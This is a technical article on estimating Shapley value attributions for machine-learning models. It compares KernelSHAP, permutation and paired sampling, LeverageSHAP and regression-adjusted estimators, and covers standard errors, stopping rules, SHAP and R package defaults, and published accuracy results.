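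The full sum has $2^d - 2$ terms, so KernelSHAP samples. It draws $n$ coalitions with probability proportional to $\mu(S)$ and fits an ordinary, unweighted regression to them, since the draws already reflect the weights. Write each coalition as a vector $z$ of ones and zeros, one entry per feature, and let

$$\hat A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j z_j^\top, \qquad \hat b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j\bigl(v(z_j) - v(\varnothing)\bigr).$$

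The entries of $\hat A$ record how often each pair of features appeared together, and those of $\hat b$ how high the output was when each feature was present. The solution, in the form Covert and Lee derive, is

$$\hat\beta = \hat A^{-1}\left(\hat b - \mathbf{1}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}^\top \hat A^{-1}\hat b - v(N) + v(\varnothing)}{\mathbf{1}^\top \hat A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The term $\hat A^{-1}\hat b$ is the regression without the constraint. The rest shifts the coefficients until they have the required sum.

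### Adding up to the prediction is no test of accuracy

Suppose a very small run of KernelSHAP on the three-feature model draws the coalitions {1}, {2} and {3}. Their values are 0, 0 and 1, so the unconstrained regression returns $(0, 0, 1)$. The constraint requires the attributions to sum to 2, so the solution spreads the missing 1 equally and returns $(1/3, 1/3, 4/3)$. If the run draws the three two-feature coalitions instead, it returns $(2/3, 2/3, 2/3)$. Both estimates are wrong even though they satisfy the constraint exactly.

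The popular check that the attributions sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction cannot detect sampling noise in KernelSHAP, because KernelSHAP constrains the attributions to have that sum at any sampling budget. Permutation sampling also passes the check, even with a single order, because the contributions along any order telescope from $v(\varnothing)$ to $v(N)$. The documentation for the Python SHAP software describes this property as a guarantee of "local accuracy", which is easy to misread as a claim about the individual attributions.

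The check is still worth running, because it can catch other mistakes, such as comparing attributions in log-odds with a prediction in probabilities.

### The original KernelSHAP against an unbiased version

The formula for $\hat\beta$ multiplies the inverse of a random matrix by a random vector, which makes the estimate's bias hard to work out. Covert and Lee could prove that the estimate converges to the Shapley values as $n$ grows, but not that it is unbiased at a given $n$. They therefore built a version that is easier to analyze by replacing the estimated matrix $\hat A$ with the exact $A$. The entries of $A$ are the probabilities that a pair of features appears together in a random coalition, and the kernel determines them exactly. The diagonal entries, for instance, are all 1/2. This leaves only $b$ to estimate, and since the solution is linear in $b$, an unbiased estimate of $b$ gives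 unbiased attributions.

The unbiased version performed much worse. In Covert and Lee's 250 runs on one census-income prediction, the original had far less variance and practically no bias. Across 100 predictions per dataset, with 256 samples per run, the unbiased version had a mean variance of 0.0208 on the census data, compared with 0.0007 for the original. On German credit data, the unbiased version's mean variance was 0.2561, compared with 0.0002 for the original.

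The reason is easier to see when $v$ is exactly additive. The original regression then fits any sample perfectly, and it returns the exact values once the sample is large enough to determine them, because chance imbalances in $\hat b$ match those in $\hat A$ and cancel. The unbiased version corrects for the average balance of the coalitions instead of their balance in the sample, so its estimates stay noisy even when $v$ is additive.

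In the same experiment, the unbiased version had a measured squared bias of 0.0002 on the census data and 0.0026 on the credit data, although its true bias is zero. Both figures are almost exactly the variance divided by 100, the number of runs, which is the amount expected from noise alone. A measured squared bias of about this size is therefore not evidence of bias.

Covert and Lee then compared how many samples each estimator needs to reach the same mean squared error. They also tested both versions with paired sampling, which draws each coalition together with its complement so that part of the noise cancels. Each figure is an estimator's sample count divided by that of the fastest estimator on the same dataset.

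| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 380.63 | 176.45 | 17,437.44 | 90.40 |
| Unbiased, paired | 128.60 | 90.61 | 422.17 | 40.44 |
| Original | 12.74 | 7.41 | 13.74 | 2.49 |
| Original, paired | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the paired original needs 1,000 samples on the census data, the plain original needs 12,740 and the unbiased version about 380,000. Provable unbiasedness is therefore a poor reason to choose an estimator. How much pairing helps is less certain, because Covert and Lee's pseudocode counts a coalition and its complement as one sample, although the pair takes two values of $v$. If the table counts the same way, the factor by which pairing reduces model calls is half what the bottom two rows suggest.

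### Standard errors from small batches

For the unbiased version the standard error follows from a textbook formula, because the estimate is a linear function of an average of independent terms. The original has no such formula. Covert and Lee get around this with batches. While the main run accumulates its $n$ samples, the software also computes a separate estimate from each successive batch of $m$ samples, with $m$ much smaller than $n$. The scatter of these small estimates gives the covariance at size $m$, and scaling gives it at size $n$:

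$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\beta_n) \approx \frac{m}{n}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\beta_m).$$

This takes no extra model calls, because the batches reuse the samples of the main run. It assumes that the variance falls as $1/n$. This has not been proved for the original KernelSHAP, but Covert and Lee plotted variance times $n$ for several predictions on three datasets and found it roughly constant.

If a run of 2,000 samples is split into 20 batches of 100, and the batch estimates of one attribution have a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of the full run is $0.10 \times \sqrt{100/2000} \approx 0.022$. An approximate 95 percent confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about ±0.044. With only 20 batches, the standard deviation is itself uncertain by about 16 percent, so quoting the result to three digits is pointless.

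The choice of $m$ is a compromise. Large batches leave few estimates to compare. If batches are very small, the regression may have no unique solution because some features always appear together. Even slightly larger batches can give estimates erratic enough to inflate the variance. A sensible minimum batch size is several times the number of features.

R-bloggers' *Kernel SHAP* explains the predictions of a neural network that estimates diamond prices from four features. For one diamond, carat added 2,379 to the predicted price with a standard error of 2.6, clarity 452 (0.8), colour 263 (0.8) and cut 56 (0.9). These standard errors are small enough that the order of the four features is not in doubt, but the article notes that they leave out the error from the background sample. Each 95% interval also covers only its own feature, so in a list of 20 features one interval on average will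 miss the true value.

### A stopping rule and a forecast

A standard error that updates during the run makes it possible to stop when the estimate is good enough. Covert and Lee propose stopping when the largest standard error is a small fraction $t$ of the distance between the largest and the smallest attribution:

$$\max_i \hat\sigma_i < t\,\bigl(\max_i \hat\beta_i - \min_i \hat\beta_i\bigr).$$

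$\hat\sigma_i$ is the standard error of feature $i$ at the current sample size, and 0.01 is their example value for $t$. Dividing by the range of the attributions allows the same $t$ to be used for a model that predicts probabilities and one that predicts house prices. With $t = 0.01$, no standard error exceeds a hundredth of that range.

Since the standard error is $s_i/\sqrt{n}$, where $s_i$ is the deviation per sample, the rule can be solved for the number of samples it will take:

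$$\hat N = \left(\frac{\max_i s_i}{t\,(\max_i \hat\beta_i - \min_i \hat\beta_i)}\right)^2.$$

With a per-sample deviation of 0.5 and a range of 0.4, $t = 0.01$ gives

$$\hat N = \left(\frac{0.5}{0.01 \times 0.4}\right)^2 = 125^2 = 15{,}625,$$

and $t = 0.05$ gives $25^2 = 625$. A pilot run of a few hundred samples is enough for a rough forecast, and so for finding out whether the job will take a minute or a night. Covert and Lee compared forecasts with the number of samples that runs went on to need. Early forecasts were too high on average, and both the excess and the scatter shrank as the run went on.

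The formula also works for permutation sampling, with orders in place of samples. In the three-feature example, the deviation and the range are both 0.5, so $t = 0.01$ requires 10,000 orders and $t = 0.05$ requires 400.

### Where the stopping rule falls short

The rule limits each attribution's standard error relative to the whole range, but it doesn't guarantee that the features are in the right order. In the example with a range of 0.4 and $t = 0.01$, the run stops once every standard error is below 0.004. Suppose two features have true attributions of 0.200 and 0.203. If their errors are independent and both standard errors are at the limit, the difference has a standard error of 0.0057, and about three runs in ten put the features in the wrong order. Reducing the standard error of the difference to half the gap would take around 222,000 samples instead of 15,625. Features 1 and 2 in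 the three-feature example have exactly equal attributions, so no number of samples can separate them, but nearly every long run will still rank one slightly above the other.

The information needed to spot such pairs is already there. The batches give the covariance between features as well as the variances, and the variance of a difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_i - \hat\beta_j) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_i) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_j) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\beta_i, \hat\beta_j).$$

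If the gap between two features' estimated Shapley attributions is smaller than about two standard errors of that gap, their order may not hold. Testing a whole ranking takes more care than checking one pair.

A single dominant feature causes a different problem, because it widens the range and so loosens the rule for every other feature. The diamond above has a range of about 2,323, nearly all of it due to carat. With $t = 0.01$, the rule would have accepted a standard error of 23 for every feature, including cut, whose attribution was 56. The actual standard errors were far smaller, but with a noisier model, sampling could have stopped with cut at 56 plus or minus 46. If all the features matter equally, the true range is zero and the observed range is only noise, so the rule may never stop the run before it reaches its cap.

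A program that checks the stopping rule after every sample may also stop too early, because it will eventually check when the estimated standard error is too low by chance. For example, the estimate is zero if the first three sampled orders give the same value. Covert and Lee's pseudocode sets no minimum number of samples. Waiting for at least about 20 batches before the first check removes most of this risk.

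Setting the tolerance in the units of the prediction is often better. If a lender wants to estimate each feature's contribution to a default probability to within one percentage point, a standard error of 0.005 is enough, whatever the range. With a per-sample standard deviation of 0.5, that takes $(0.5/0.005)^2 = 10{,}000$ samples. Neither form of the rule accounts for bias or the error from the background rows.

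### Sampling rows together with coalitions

An estimator can also sample background rows while it samples feature orders. Suppose again that features 2 and 3 are 0 in every background row and that feature 1 is 0 in half of the rows and 1 in the other half, so that the target is $(0.25, 0.75, 1)$. Permutation sampling with one freshly drawn row per order gives feature 1 a contribution of 1 when the row has $x_1 = 0$ and feature 2 has already been added. This happens a quarter of the time, so the estimate is correct on average for the full background. The standard deviation per order is 0.43, so the standard error after 100 orders is 0.043, which includes the error from sampling rows.

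Averaging over 100 rows at every step would lower the standard deviation per order to 0.25 and cut the variance to a third, but each order would take 100 times as many model calls. For the same number of calls, the one-row scheme is far more accurate in this example. SHAP's sampling explainer draws background rows in a similar way, and its documentation recommends it for large background sets, up to the whole training set.

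Covert and Lee use the same idea for global attributions such as SAGE, a method that divides a model's predictive performance over a whole dataset among its features. Computing $v(S)$ exactly would require running the model on the full dataset for every coalition, so they draw one data row with each coalition and average over rows through the regression. On two datasets, the estimators that computed the full average for each coalition were too slow to run to convergence. Only the one-row versions with paired sampling reached $t = 0.01$ on both datasets within the number of samples tested.

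### The same rule with linked estimates

The stopping rule depends on the standard error being right, and newer estimators can make that harder. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-Shapley*, replace one large regression with many small ones. Each iteration draws a fresh batch of coalitions and blends the result with the previous estimate,

$$\beta^{(n+1)} = w\,\beta^{(n)} + (1-w)\,\delta^{(n+1)},$$

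where $w$ is a fixed weight between 0 and 1 and $\delta^{(n+1)}$ carries the new information. A penalty on large values of $\delta$ steadies the updates, and the sum constraint still holds at every step. The method stops when

$$\max_i \sigma_i^{(n)} < \epsilon\,\bigl(\max_i \beta_i^{(n)} - \min_i \beta_i^{(n)}\bigr), \qquad \sigma_i^{(n)} = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\beta_i^{(n)})/n},$$

with a tolerance $\epsilon$ of, for example, 0.025.

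Here $\sigma_i^{(n)}$ is a different quantity from the one in Covert and Lee's rule, though the two rules look similar. The algorithm computes the variance from the successive estimates $\beta^{(1)}, \dots, \beta^{(n)}$ and divides it by $n$, which would give the standard error of their average if they were independent. But each estimate contains part of the one before, and the algorithm returns the last one. Once the effect of the starting point has faded, further iterations with batches of the same size don't make the latest estimate more precise, yet $\sigma_i^{(n)}$ keeps shrinking.

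Suppose the estimates' fluctuations have settled at a standard deviation of 0.05, and the range is 0.4. With $\epsilon = 0.025$, the threshold is 0.01, and the rule stops the algorithm after about 25 iterations, when $0.05/\sqrt{n}$ falls to 0.01. The returned estimate still has a standard deviation of 0.05, five times the threshold. Fan and colleagues prove that the method converges, but their proof lets the batch size grow without limit, which removes this noise.

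Fan and colleagues still report useful speedups. For a neural network trained on New York Airbnb listings, a stabilised variant of their method took 4.9 seconds to produce a global attribution, compared with 32.8 seconds for SAGE. For single predictions on bike-rental data, the basic method took 8.5 seconds and KernelSHAP took 12.6. All the methods ran to the same convergence threshold, so some of the speedup may come from the new method satisfying that threshold more easily. Its estimates had correlations of 0.97 and 0.96 with those of the slower methods in these two cases, but a correlation can stay high even if the penalty pulls all the attributions closer together. Running the method several times from scratch and comparing the final estimates would give a valid standard error.

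### What the software does by default

The most widely used software, SHAP, has no stopping rule by default. Its kernel explainer evaluates $2d + 2{,}048$ coalitions per prediction, where $d$ is the number of features, and returns the attributions without standard errors. That budget covers every coalition for up to 11 features, but for 20 features it covers only 2,088 of 1,048,576, or 0.2 percent. It hardly grows with the number of features, reaching only 2,248 coalitions for 100 features. With a per-sample deviation of 0.5, the default for 20 features gives a standard error of about 0.011, which may be fine for an attribution of 0.3 and useless for one of 0.01.

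Another default matters more for models with many features. Since version 0.47.0, released in March 2025, the kernel explainer selects ten features before the final regression unless the user changes the `l1_reg` setting. In a model with 30 features, at least 20 therefore receive an attribution of exactly zero, and the rest account for the whole difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Averaging many runs does not remove the resulting bias. The zeros also look like a finding about the model, when they may only reflect this setting.

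The permutation explainer in SHAP goes through each random order forwards and then backwards. One double pass gives exact attributions for models in which features interact at most in pairs, such as the three-feature example. The older `shap_values` call makes ten double passes, each with $2(d+1)$ evaluations, for a total of 420 with 20 features. The `error_bounds` option is off by default. Tessl, a third-party reference for programmers, lists a default limit of 500 evaluations when the user calls the explainer directly, which is enough for only two double passes with 100 features.

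SHAP's main interface automatically chooses an estimator to suit the model and the way of filling in absent features, so many users never pick one themselves. A report should therefore name the explainer that ran and the SHAP version. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.52.0 corrected how the permutation explainer calculates its evaluation limit in `shap_values`, so the same script may run a different number of evaluations before and after the update.

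Alibi, a Python explanation library that builds on the SHAP software, also defaults to $2d + 2{,}048$, as Seldon's *KernelSHAP* documents, and so does the RAPIDS version for graphics processors. Alibi sorts the features by the size of their attributions but reports no standard errors. Seldon sensibly advises users to vary the number of samples and see how much the attributions change before deploying an explainer, but nothing in the output prompts them to do this.

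The main R packages estimate their own sampling error. *kernelshap* computes exact values for up to eight features. Beyond that, it evaluates the smallest and largest coalitions exactly, samples the rest, and applies Covert and Lee's stopping rule with $t = 0.005$. Its companion function *permshap* does the same for permutation sampling with $t = 0.01$. Both return standard errors and a flag for each prediction showing whether the run met the tolerance or hit its cap. *shapr*, by Jullum, Lingjærde and colleagues, estimates conditional Shapley values and stops when every standard deviation is below 2% of the range.

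| Software | Default budget for sampling | Stops at | Standard errors by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, kernel explainer | $2d + 2{,}048$ coalitions | no rule | no |
| SHAP, permutation explainer | 10 double passes (older call) | no rule | no |
| Alibi (Seldon) | $2d + 2{,}048$ coalitions | no rule | no |
| *kernelshap* | up to 100 rounds of $2d$ coalitions | $t = 0.005$ | yes |
| *permshap* | up to $10d$ double passes | $t = 0.01$ | yes |
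| *shapr* (Jullum and colleagues) | no upper limit | $t = 0.02$ | yes |

The number of samples needed is proportional to $1/t^2$, so the tolerances differ more than they seem to. For the same estimator, $t = 0.005$ takes 16 times as many samples as $t = 0.02$. Saying that an estimate has "converged" therefore tells readers little unless $t$ is also reported.

Convergence also does not guarantee that the program is computing the right quantity. In July 2025, ModelOriented (2025), the group behind the *kernelshap* package, fixed an error in its kernel weights. The effect was typically very small, and zero for models with interactions between at most two features, but earlier versions could report small standard errors around slightly wrong values. The fix also made the exact results of the package's two methods agree. Comparing such results can reveal errors that standard errors do not measure.

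Python users can get standard errors by running the explainer ten times with different seeds, with the selection of ten features turned off and the background rows kept fixed. (Seldon gives 0 or False as the value that disables the selection in Alibi.) The standard deviation across the ten runs is the standard error of a single run, and the standard error of their average is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$. If the standard deviation for some feature is 0.03, the average has a standard error of about 0.0095, and reaching 0.005 would take 36 runs. If each run also used new background rows, the standard deviation would include the error from sampling those rows.

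## Reduce the error without more model calls

Reducing a standard error from 0.03 to 0.005 by averaging takes 36 repeated runs. A better estimator can reach the same accuracy with fewer evaluations of $v$, either by choosing coalitions whose errors cancel or by making better use of the values already computed. Below, a budget is the number of evaluations of $v$, one per coalition, so a coalition and its complement count as two.

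### Evaluate each coalition with its complement

In the three-feature model $x_1 x_2 + x_3$, the order 3, 1, 2 gives feature 2 all the credit for the product, because feature 2 is added after feature 1. The reverse order, 2, 1, 3, gives all of it to feature 1. The average of the two attributions is $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$, which is exact, as is the average for every other order and its reverse. Paired sampling uses this property. Permutation samplers follow each random order with its reverse, and KernelSHAP evaluates each random coalition $S$ together with its complement $\bar S$, the features not in $S$.

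Pairing each order with its reverse still leaves some noise when three features interact. Suppose $v$ is 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise, so that each Shapley value is 1/3. A feature receives 1 if it arrives last and 0 if it doesn't, which gives a variance of 2/9 for one order and 1/9 for the average of two independent orders. The average over an order and its reverse is 1/2 if the feature comes first or last and 0 if it comes in the middle. Its variance is 1/18, half that of two independent orders for the same number of evaluations.

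In KernelSHAP, each pair contributes one equation to the regression:

$$\sum_{i \in S} \hat\phi_i = \tfrac12\bigl[v(S) - v(\bar S) + v(N) - v(\varnothing)\bigr].$$

For the three-feature model, the pair {1} and {2, 3} gives $\hat\phi_1 = (0 - 1 + 2 - 0)/2 = 0.5$, and the pair {2} and {1, 3} gives $\hat\phi_2 = 0.5$. The sum constraint then gives $\hat\phi_3 = 1$. These four evaluations, plus those of the empty and full coalitions, give the exact answer, whereas the unpaired coalitions {1}, {2} and {3} gave $(1/3, 1/3, 4/3)$. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved in *Shapley Values* that paired coalitions always give exact values if features interact at most in pairs. Any $d - 1$ pairs with linearly independent coalitions are enough, and a single feature order with its reverse is also enough.

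The two kinds of pairing differ when only some features have complicated interactions. In an example by Mayer and Wüthrich, features 1 and 2 interact only with each other, while features 3, 4 and 5 interact in a more complex way. One order and its reverse gave the exact values for features 1 and 2, −0.8153 and −0.1830. Paired KernelSHAP still estimated feature 1 at −0.8593 after 100 random samples. The single pair of orders also gave the exact total for features 3 to 5, but divided it poorly among them, giving feature 4 a value of 1.48 instead of 0.60.

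With ten features, a pair of KernelSHAP coalitions takes two model evaluations, while permutation sampling takes about 20 for a feature ordering and its reverse. In a ten-feature test with interactions of every order, paired permutation sampling had lower variance per sample, but paired KernelSHAP had lower variance per evaluation.

### Only the odd part of $v$ matters

The reason pairing works lies in the Shapley value itself. Let $S$ be the features that arrive before feature $i$ in some order. In the reverse order, the features before $i$ are the ones that used to come after it. Averaging the two contributions of $i$ and regrouping the terms gives

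$$\tfrac12\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) + v(\bar S) - v(\bar S \setminus \{i\})\bigr] = v_{\text{odd}}(S \cup \{i\}) - v_{\text{odd}}(S),$$

$$\text{where}\quad v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \tfrac12\bigl[v(S) - v(\bar S)\bigr].$$

The rest of $v$ is the even part, $\tfrac12[v(S) + v(\bar S)]$, which doesn't affect the Shapley value because the Shapley value is an average over all orders. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) proved in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* that paired sampling makes the regression fit the odd and even parts separately, so the even part can't add noise to the attributions. In the three-feature example, the odd part is $-1 + 0.5 z_1 + 0.5 z_2 + z_3$, where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. This function is additive, so KernelSHAP fits it without error.

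Pairing can also increase the variance. Suppose $v$ is 1 when an odd number of three features are present and 0 otherwise. Along any order, the contributions are 1, −1 and 1. Reversing the order swaps the first and last features, which both contribute 1, so each feature receives the same contribution as before and the second order adds no information. The average over the pair has a variance of 8/9, twice the variance of 4/9 for the average over two independent orders.

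For KernelSHAP, the variance formulas of Mayer and Wüthrich imply a simple condition. The additive fit leaves a residual, which has an odd and an even part of its own. Write $V_{\text{odd}}$ and $V_{\text{even}}$ for the variance that each part contributes per evaluation. With $m$ evaluations in a large sample, the variance is

$$\frac{V_{\text{odd}} + V_{\text{even}}}{m} \ \text{ without pairing}, \qquad \frac{2\,V_{\text{odd}}}{m} \ \text{ with pairing}.$$

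The factor of 2 appears because $m$ evaluations make only $m/2$ pairs. Pairing therefore helps when $V_{\text{even}}$ is larger than $V_{\text{odd}}$. This is likely for most models, because interactions between two features usually matter more than those among three, and pairing removes all the noise from two-feature interactions.

Covert and Lee may have counted each pair as one sample, so the size of the gain from pairing in their results is somewhat uncertain. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, measured budgets in model evaluations instead. At ten evaluations per feature, pairing cut KernelSHAP's mean squared error by a factor of 4.5 to 44 across their eight datasets. SHAP's kernel explainer already uses pairs, so its users get this gain by default.

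### Draw every coalition size equally often

KernelSHAP samples coalitions in proportion to their regression weights, which are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With 100 features, about a fifth of its draws are coalitions with exactly one feature present or one absent. Musco and Witter point out that this sampling rule is a heuristic. Their method, LeverageSHAP, instead uses leverage scores, a standard measure of how strongly a single row of data can affect a regression.

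The score for a coalition with $s$ of the $d$ features is the product of two factors. One is the regression weight, which is proportional to $1/\bigl[\binom{d}{s}\,s(d-s)\bigr]$. The other is the squared length of the coalition's row of ones and zeros after subtracting the row's mean, and this is proportional to $s(d-s)$. The $s(d-s)$ terms cancel, leaving

$$\ell(S) = \binom{d}{s}^{-1}.$$

There are $\binom{d}{s}$ coalitions of size $s$, so every size has the same total score. The sampler picks a size uniformly at random, then a random coalition of that size. With 100 features, only 2 percent of the draws now have exactly one feature present or exactly one absent. Because the draws no longer match the regression weights, the fit has to weight each coalition by its regression weight divided by its sampling probability. LeverageSHAP also pairs coalitions and never evaluates the same one twice.

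The 2026 revision of the experiments separates these effects. The table gives the mean relative squared error, $\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2 / \|\phi\|^2$, over 100 runs with ten evaluations per feature.

| Estimator | California housing | Adult income | NHANES health survey | Communities and crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, unpaired | 0.0300 | 0.0596 | 0.0542 | 0.1180 |
| LeverageSHAP, unpaired | 0.0124 | 0.0425 | 0.0332 | 0.0672 |
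| KernelSHAP, paired | 0.0007 | 0.0064 | 0.0077 | 0.0257 |
| KernelSHAP, SHAP software | 0.0030 | 0.0104 | 0.0071 | 0.0231 |
| LeverageSHAP | 0.0002 | 0.0042 | 0.0051 | 0.0139 |

Most of the improvement comes from pairing. Going from paired KernelSHAP to LeverageSHAP reduces the error by a further factor of 1.5 to 2.8. LeverageSHAP had half the squared error of the SHAP software on average over all datasets and budgets, excluding cases where both were exact. Since squared error falls roughly in proportion to $1/m$, halving it would otherwise take about twice as many evaluations. The remaining error isn't negligible. On the crime data, the relative squared error of 0.0139 means that the error vector is still about 12 percent as long as the attribution vector.

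### What the sample bounds guarantee

LeverageSHAP comes with a guarantee. With probability $1 - \delta$, its squared error satisfies

$$\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2 \le \epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2 \qquad\text{after}\qquad m = O\!\left(d \log\frac{d}{\delta} + \frac{d}{\epsilon\,\delta}\right)$$

evaluations. Musco and Witter summarise this as $d \log d$ evaluations, but for an accurate estimate the second term is the larger one. With 20 features, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the first term is about 120 and the second is 4,000, before the unknown constants that the $O$ notation hides. The guarantee also covers a slightly different algorithm from the released software, which fixes the number of coalitions of each size in advance.

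The quantity $\gamma$ measures how far $v$ is from additive:

$$\gamma = \frac{\sum_S w(S)\,r(S)^2}{\frac1d \sum_i (\phi_i - \bar\phi)^2}, \qquad r(S) = v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i,$$

where the first sum runs over all coalitions except the empty and full ones, $w(S) = 1/\bigl[\binom{d}{s}\,s(d-s)\bigr]$ and $\bar\phi$ is the mean attribution. An additive $v$ has $\gamma = 0$. On four datasets with 4 to 12 features, the median $\gamma$ was between 0.14 and 0.40, and at least three quarters of the explained cases had a value below 1. When Musco and Witter built artificial value functions with larger $\gamma$, all the regression estimators became less accurate.

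However, $\gamma$ can overstate the error. The three-feature example has $\gamma = 3$, yet two pairs of coalitions give its exact Shapley values. Its residual is entirely even, so pairing removes it, but $\gamma$ still includes all of it.

*A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) proved the first bounds of this type for KernelSHAP. In the worst case, KernelSHAP needs about $\log d$ times as many evaluations as leverage sampling. But it can need far fewer if $v$ departs from additivity mainly in very small and very large coalitions, where KernelSHAP samples most. In tests on tree models, leverage sampling was clearly better than sampling with KernelSHAP's weights. The bounds also help explain the poor results of Covert and Lee's unbiased version. Its error depends on the size of $v$ as a whole, while the regression's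 error depends only on the part of $v$ that an additive model can't fit.

Chen and colleagues also tried a compromise between the two sampling schemes, drawing size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(d-s)}$. It was marginally worse than leverage sampling in their tests, so the choice between these two matters little in practice. *Adalina* (2026) derives the same proportions by minimising the estimation error within its own framework, and the general sampling rule behind RegressionMSR, a method described below, reduces to them for Shapley values.

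Users can't choose the number of evaluations from any of these bounds, because the bounds depend on the values of $v$ for all coalitions. Standard errors from the run itself are more useful. Covert and Lee's batch method for computing them assumes that KernelSHAP's variance falls as $1/n$ in the number of samples $n$. Mayer and Wüthrich later proved this for large samples and derived a variance formula that doesn't need batches. In their four-feature test, the formula was already accurate at 256 samples.

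### Fit a surrogate, then correct it

KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP fit an additive model to the sampled values of $v$. A richer surrogate, such as an ensemble of decision trees, can also capture interactions. The trees take each coalition's on/off pattern as input, and TreeSHAP can compute the ensemble's exact Shapley values without further calls to the original model.

Those values are exact for the surrogate, but the surrogate may differ from $v$ however much data it is fitted to. Suppose the surrogate in the three-feature example is one tree with a single split. The best fit to all eight coalitions splits on feature 3 and predicts 0.25 without it and 1.25 with it, so the surrogate's Shapley values are $(0, 0, 1)$. More evaluations won't help, because all eight coalitions have already been used. Larger trees have the same problem to a lesser degree.

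The remedy is to estimate the Shapley values of what the surrogate missed. Shapley values are linear in $v$, so for any surrogate $g$,

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(g) + \phi_i(v - g).$$

In the example, the residual $v - g$ has Shapley values $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, and adding them to those of $g$ gives the exact answer. In practice, sampling only estimates the residual's Shapley values, but the noise depends on the size of $v - g$ instead of $v$. The noise is therefore small when the surrogate $g$ is close to $v$.

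RegressionMSR, by Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, works this way. MSR stands for maximum sample reuse, because every evaluated coalition contributes to the estimate for every feature:

$$\hat\phi_i = \phi_i(g) + \frac1m \sum_{j=1}^m \bigl[v(S_j) - g(S_j)\bigr]\,\frac{a_i(S_j)}{q(S_j)}.$$

Here $q(S)$ is the probability of drawing $S$. If $i$ is in $S$, the factor $a_i(S)$ is the Shapley weight for adding $i$ to the rest of $S$. If $i$ isn't in $S$, it is the negative of the weight for adding $i$ to $S$. If $g$ is additive and LeverageSHAP's regression fits it to the same coalitions, the correction is zero and the estimate is the same as LeverageSHAP's.

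With trees, using the same coalitions to fit and to correct biases the estimate. The trees have already adapted to those coalitions, so their residuals are too small and the correction falls short. The bias vanishes once the sample includes every coalition, but cross-fitting removes it at any sample size. It splits the coalitions into, say, ten groups, trains a surrogate on nine and corrects it on the tenth, then repeats this for each group and averages the results. Witter and colleagues tested both versions on Shapley values and related values, and found the cross-fitted trees more accurate in 90 of 112 comparisons. The version without cross-fitting ran 2.6 to 9.9 times faster, but its error was typically 1.8 times as large.

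At 40 evaluations per feature, the cross-fitted trees had an average squared error 3.4 times lower than LeverageSHAP's and 6.5 times lower than SHAP's kernel explainer's. The advantage varied widely between datasets. On the Adult income data, where the explained model was a neural network, the error was about 31 times lower than LeverageSHAP's, but on a synthetic dataset with independent features the two methods had nearly the same error. At small budgets the trees did worse than KernelSHAP because they had too few coalitions to train on.

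### OddSHAP

OddSHAP, by Fumagalli and colleagues, uses trees only to decide which interactions to include in a regression. The regression fits a surrogate that is a weighted sum of functions $\chi_T(S) = (-1)^{|S \cap T|}$, one for each chosen set of features $T$. Each function is 1 if $S$ contains an even number of the features in $T$, and −1 if it contains an odd number. If $T$ has an odd number of features, replacing $S$ with its complement flips the sign, so $\chi_T$ is an odd function. If $T$ has an even number, $\chi_T$ is even and can't affect the Shapley values, so OddSHAP leaves it out.

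The algorithm first evaluates paired coalitions and fits boosted trees to them. It then picks the strongest interactions among three, five or more features from the trees, adds the single features and runs the regression. By default, it allows one term for every ten evaluations, so 30 features and 3,000 evaluations give 300 terms, 270 of them interactions. Like KernelSHAP, the method would return exact values if it evaluated every coalition, even if it had picked the interactions badly.

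With 10,000 evaluations, the interactions reduced the squared error at least sixfold compared with LeverageSHAP, and 62-fold on breast-cancer data. Adding too many terms caused overfitting and made the estimates worse. The regression time grows with the cube of the budget, so doubling the budget makes the regression take eight times as long. With fewer than ten evaluations per feature, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the trees, without correcting for the trees' approximation error.

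### Fixed and stratified coalitions

Choosing the coalitions by a fixed rule removes the variation between runs, but not necessarily the error. The simplest rule is to evaluate only the coalitions with exactly one feature present or exactly one absent. Suppose a model has four features, and $v$ is 1 when the first three are present and 0 otherwise. The exact attribution is $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0)$. KernelSHAP's regression on those eight coalitions returns $(0.375, 0.375, 0.375, -0.125)$ on every run, so the fourth feature gets a negative attribution even though the model ignores it.

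More elaborate designs need an assumption about $v$. Fumagalli and colleagues tested one that assumes no interaction involves more than four features. It uses a fixed set of coalitions, whose number grows with the square of the number of features. It was more accurate than OddSHAP on most of the tree models at similar budgets, but it did much worse on a language model and an image model because larger interactions mattered there.

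Stratified sampling fixes how many coalitions of each size to draw, then picks them at random within each size. Stratified SVARM, introduced in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023), keeps two averages of $v$ for each feature and coalition size, one over coalitions with the feature and one over coalitions without it. It estimates the Shapley value from the differences between these averages. The method calculates the averages for the smallest and largest coalitions exactly and estimates the others without bias. Because it estimates the two averages separately before subtracting them, each can be noisier than a direct estimate of their difference if $v$ is large compared with the effect of one feature.

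LeverageSHAP's software also stratifies by size, but this adds little. On the larger datasets, its errors were within 20 percent of those from a version with random counts. Avoiding repeated coalitions also made little difference on those datasets. With few features, avoiding repeats reduced the error by a factor of 1.1 to 10, with the largest gain when the budget was close to the total number of coalitions.

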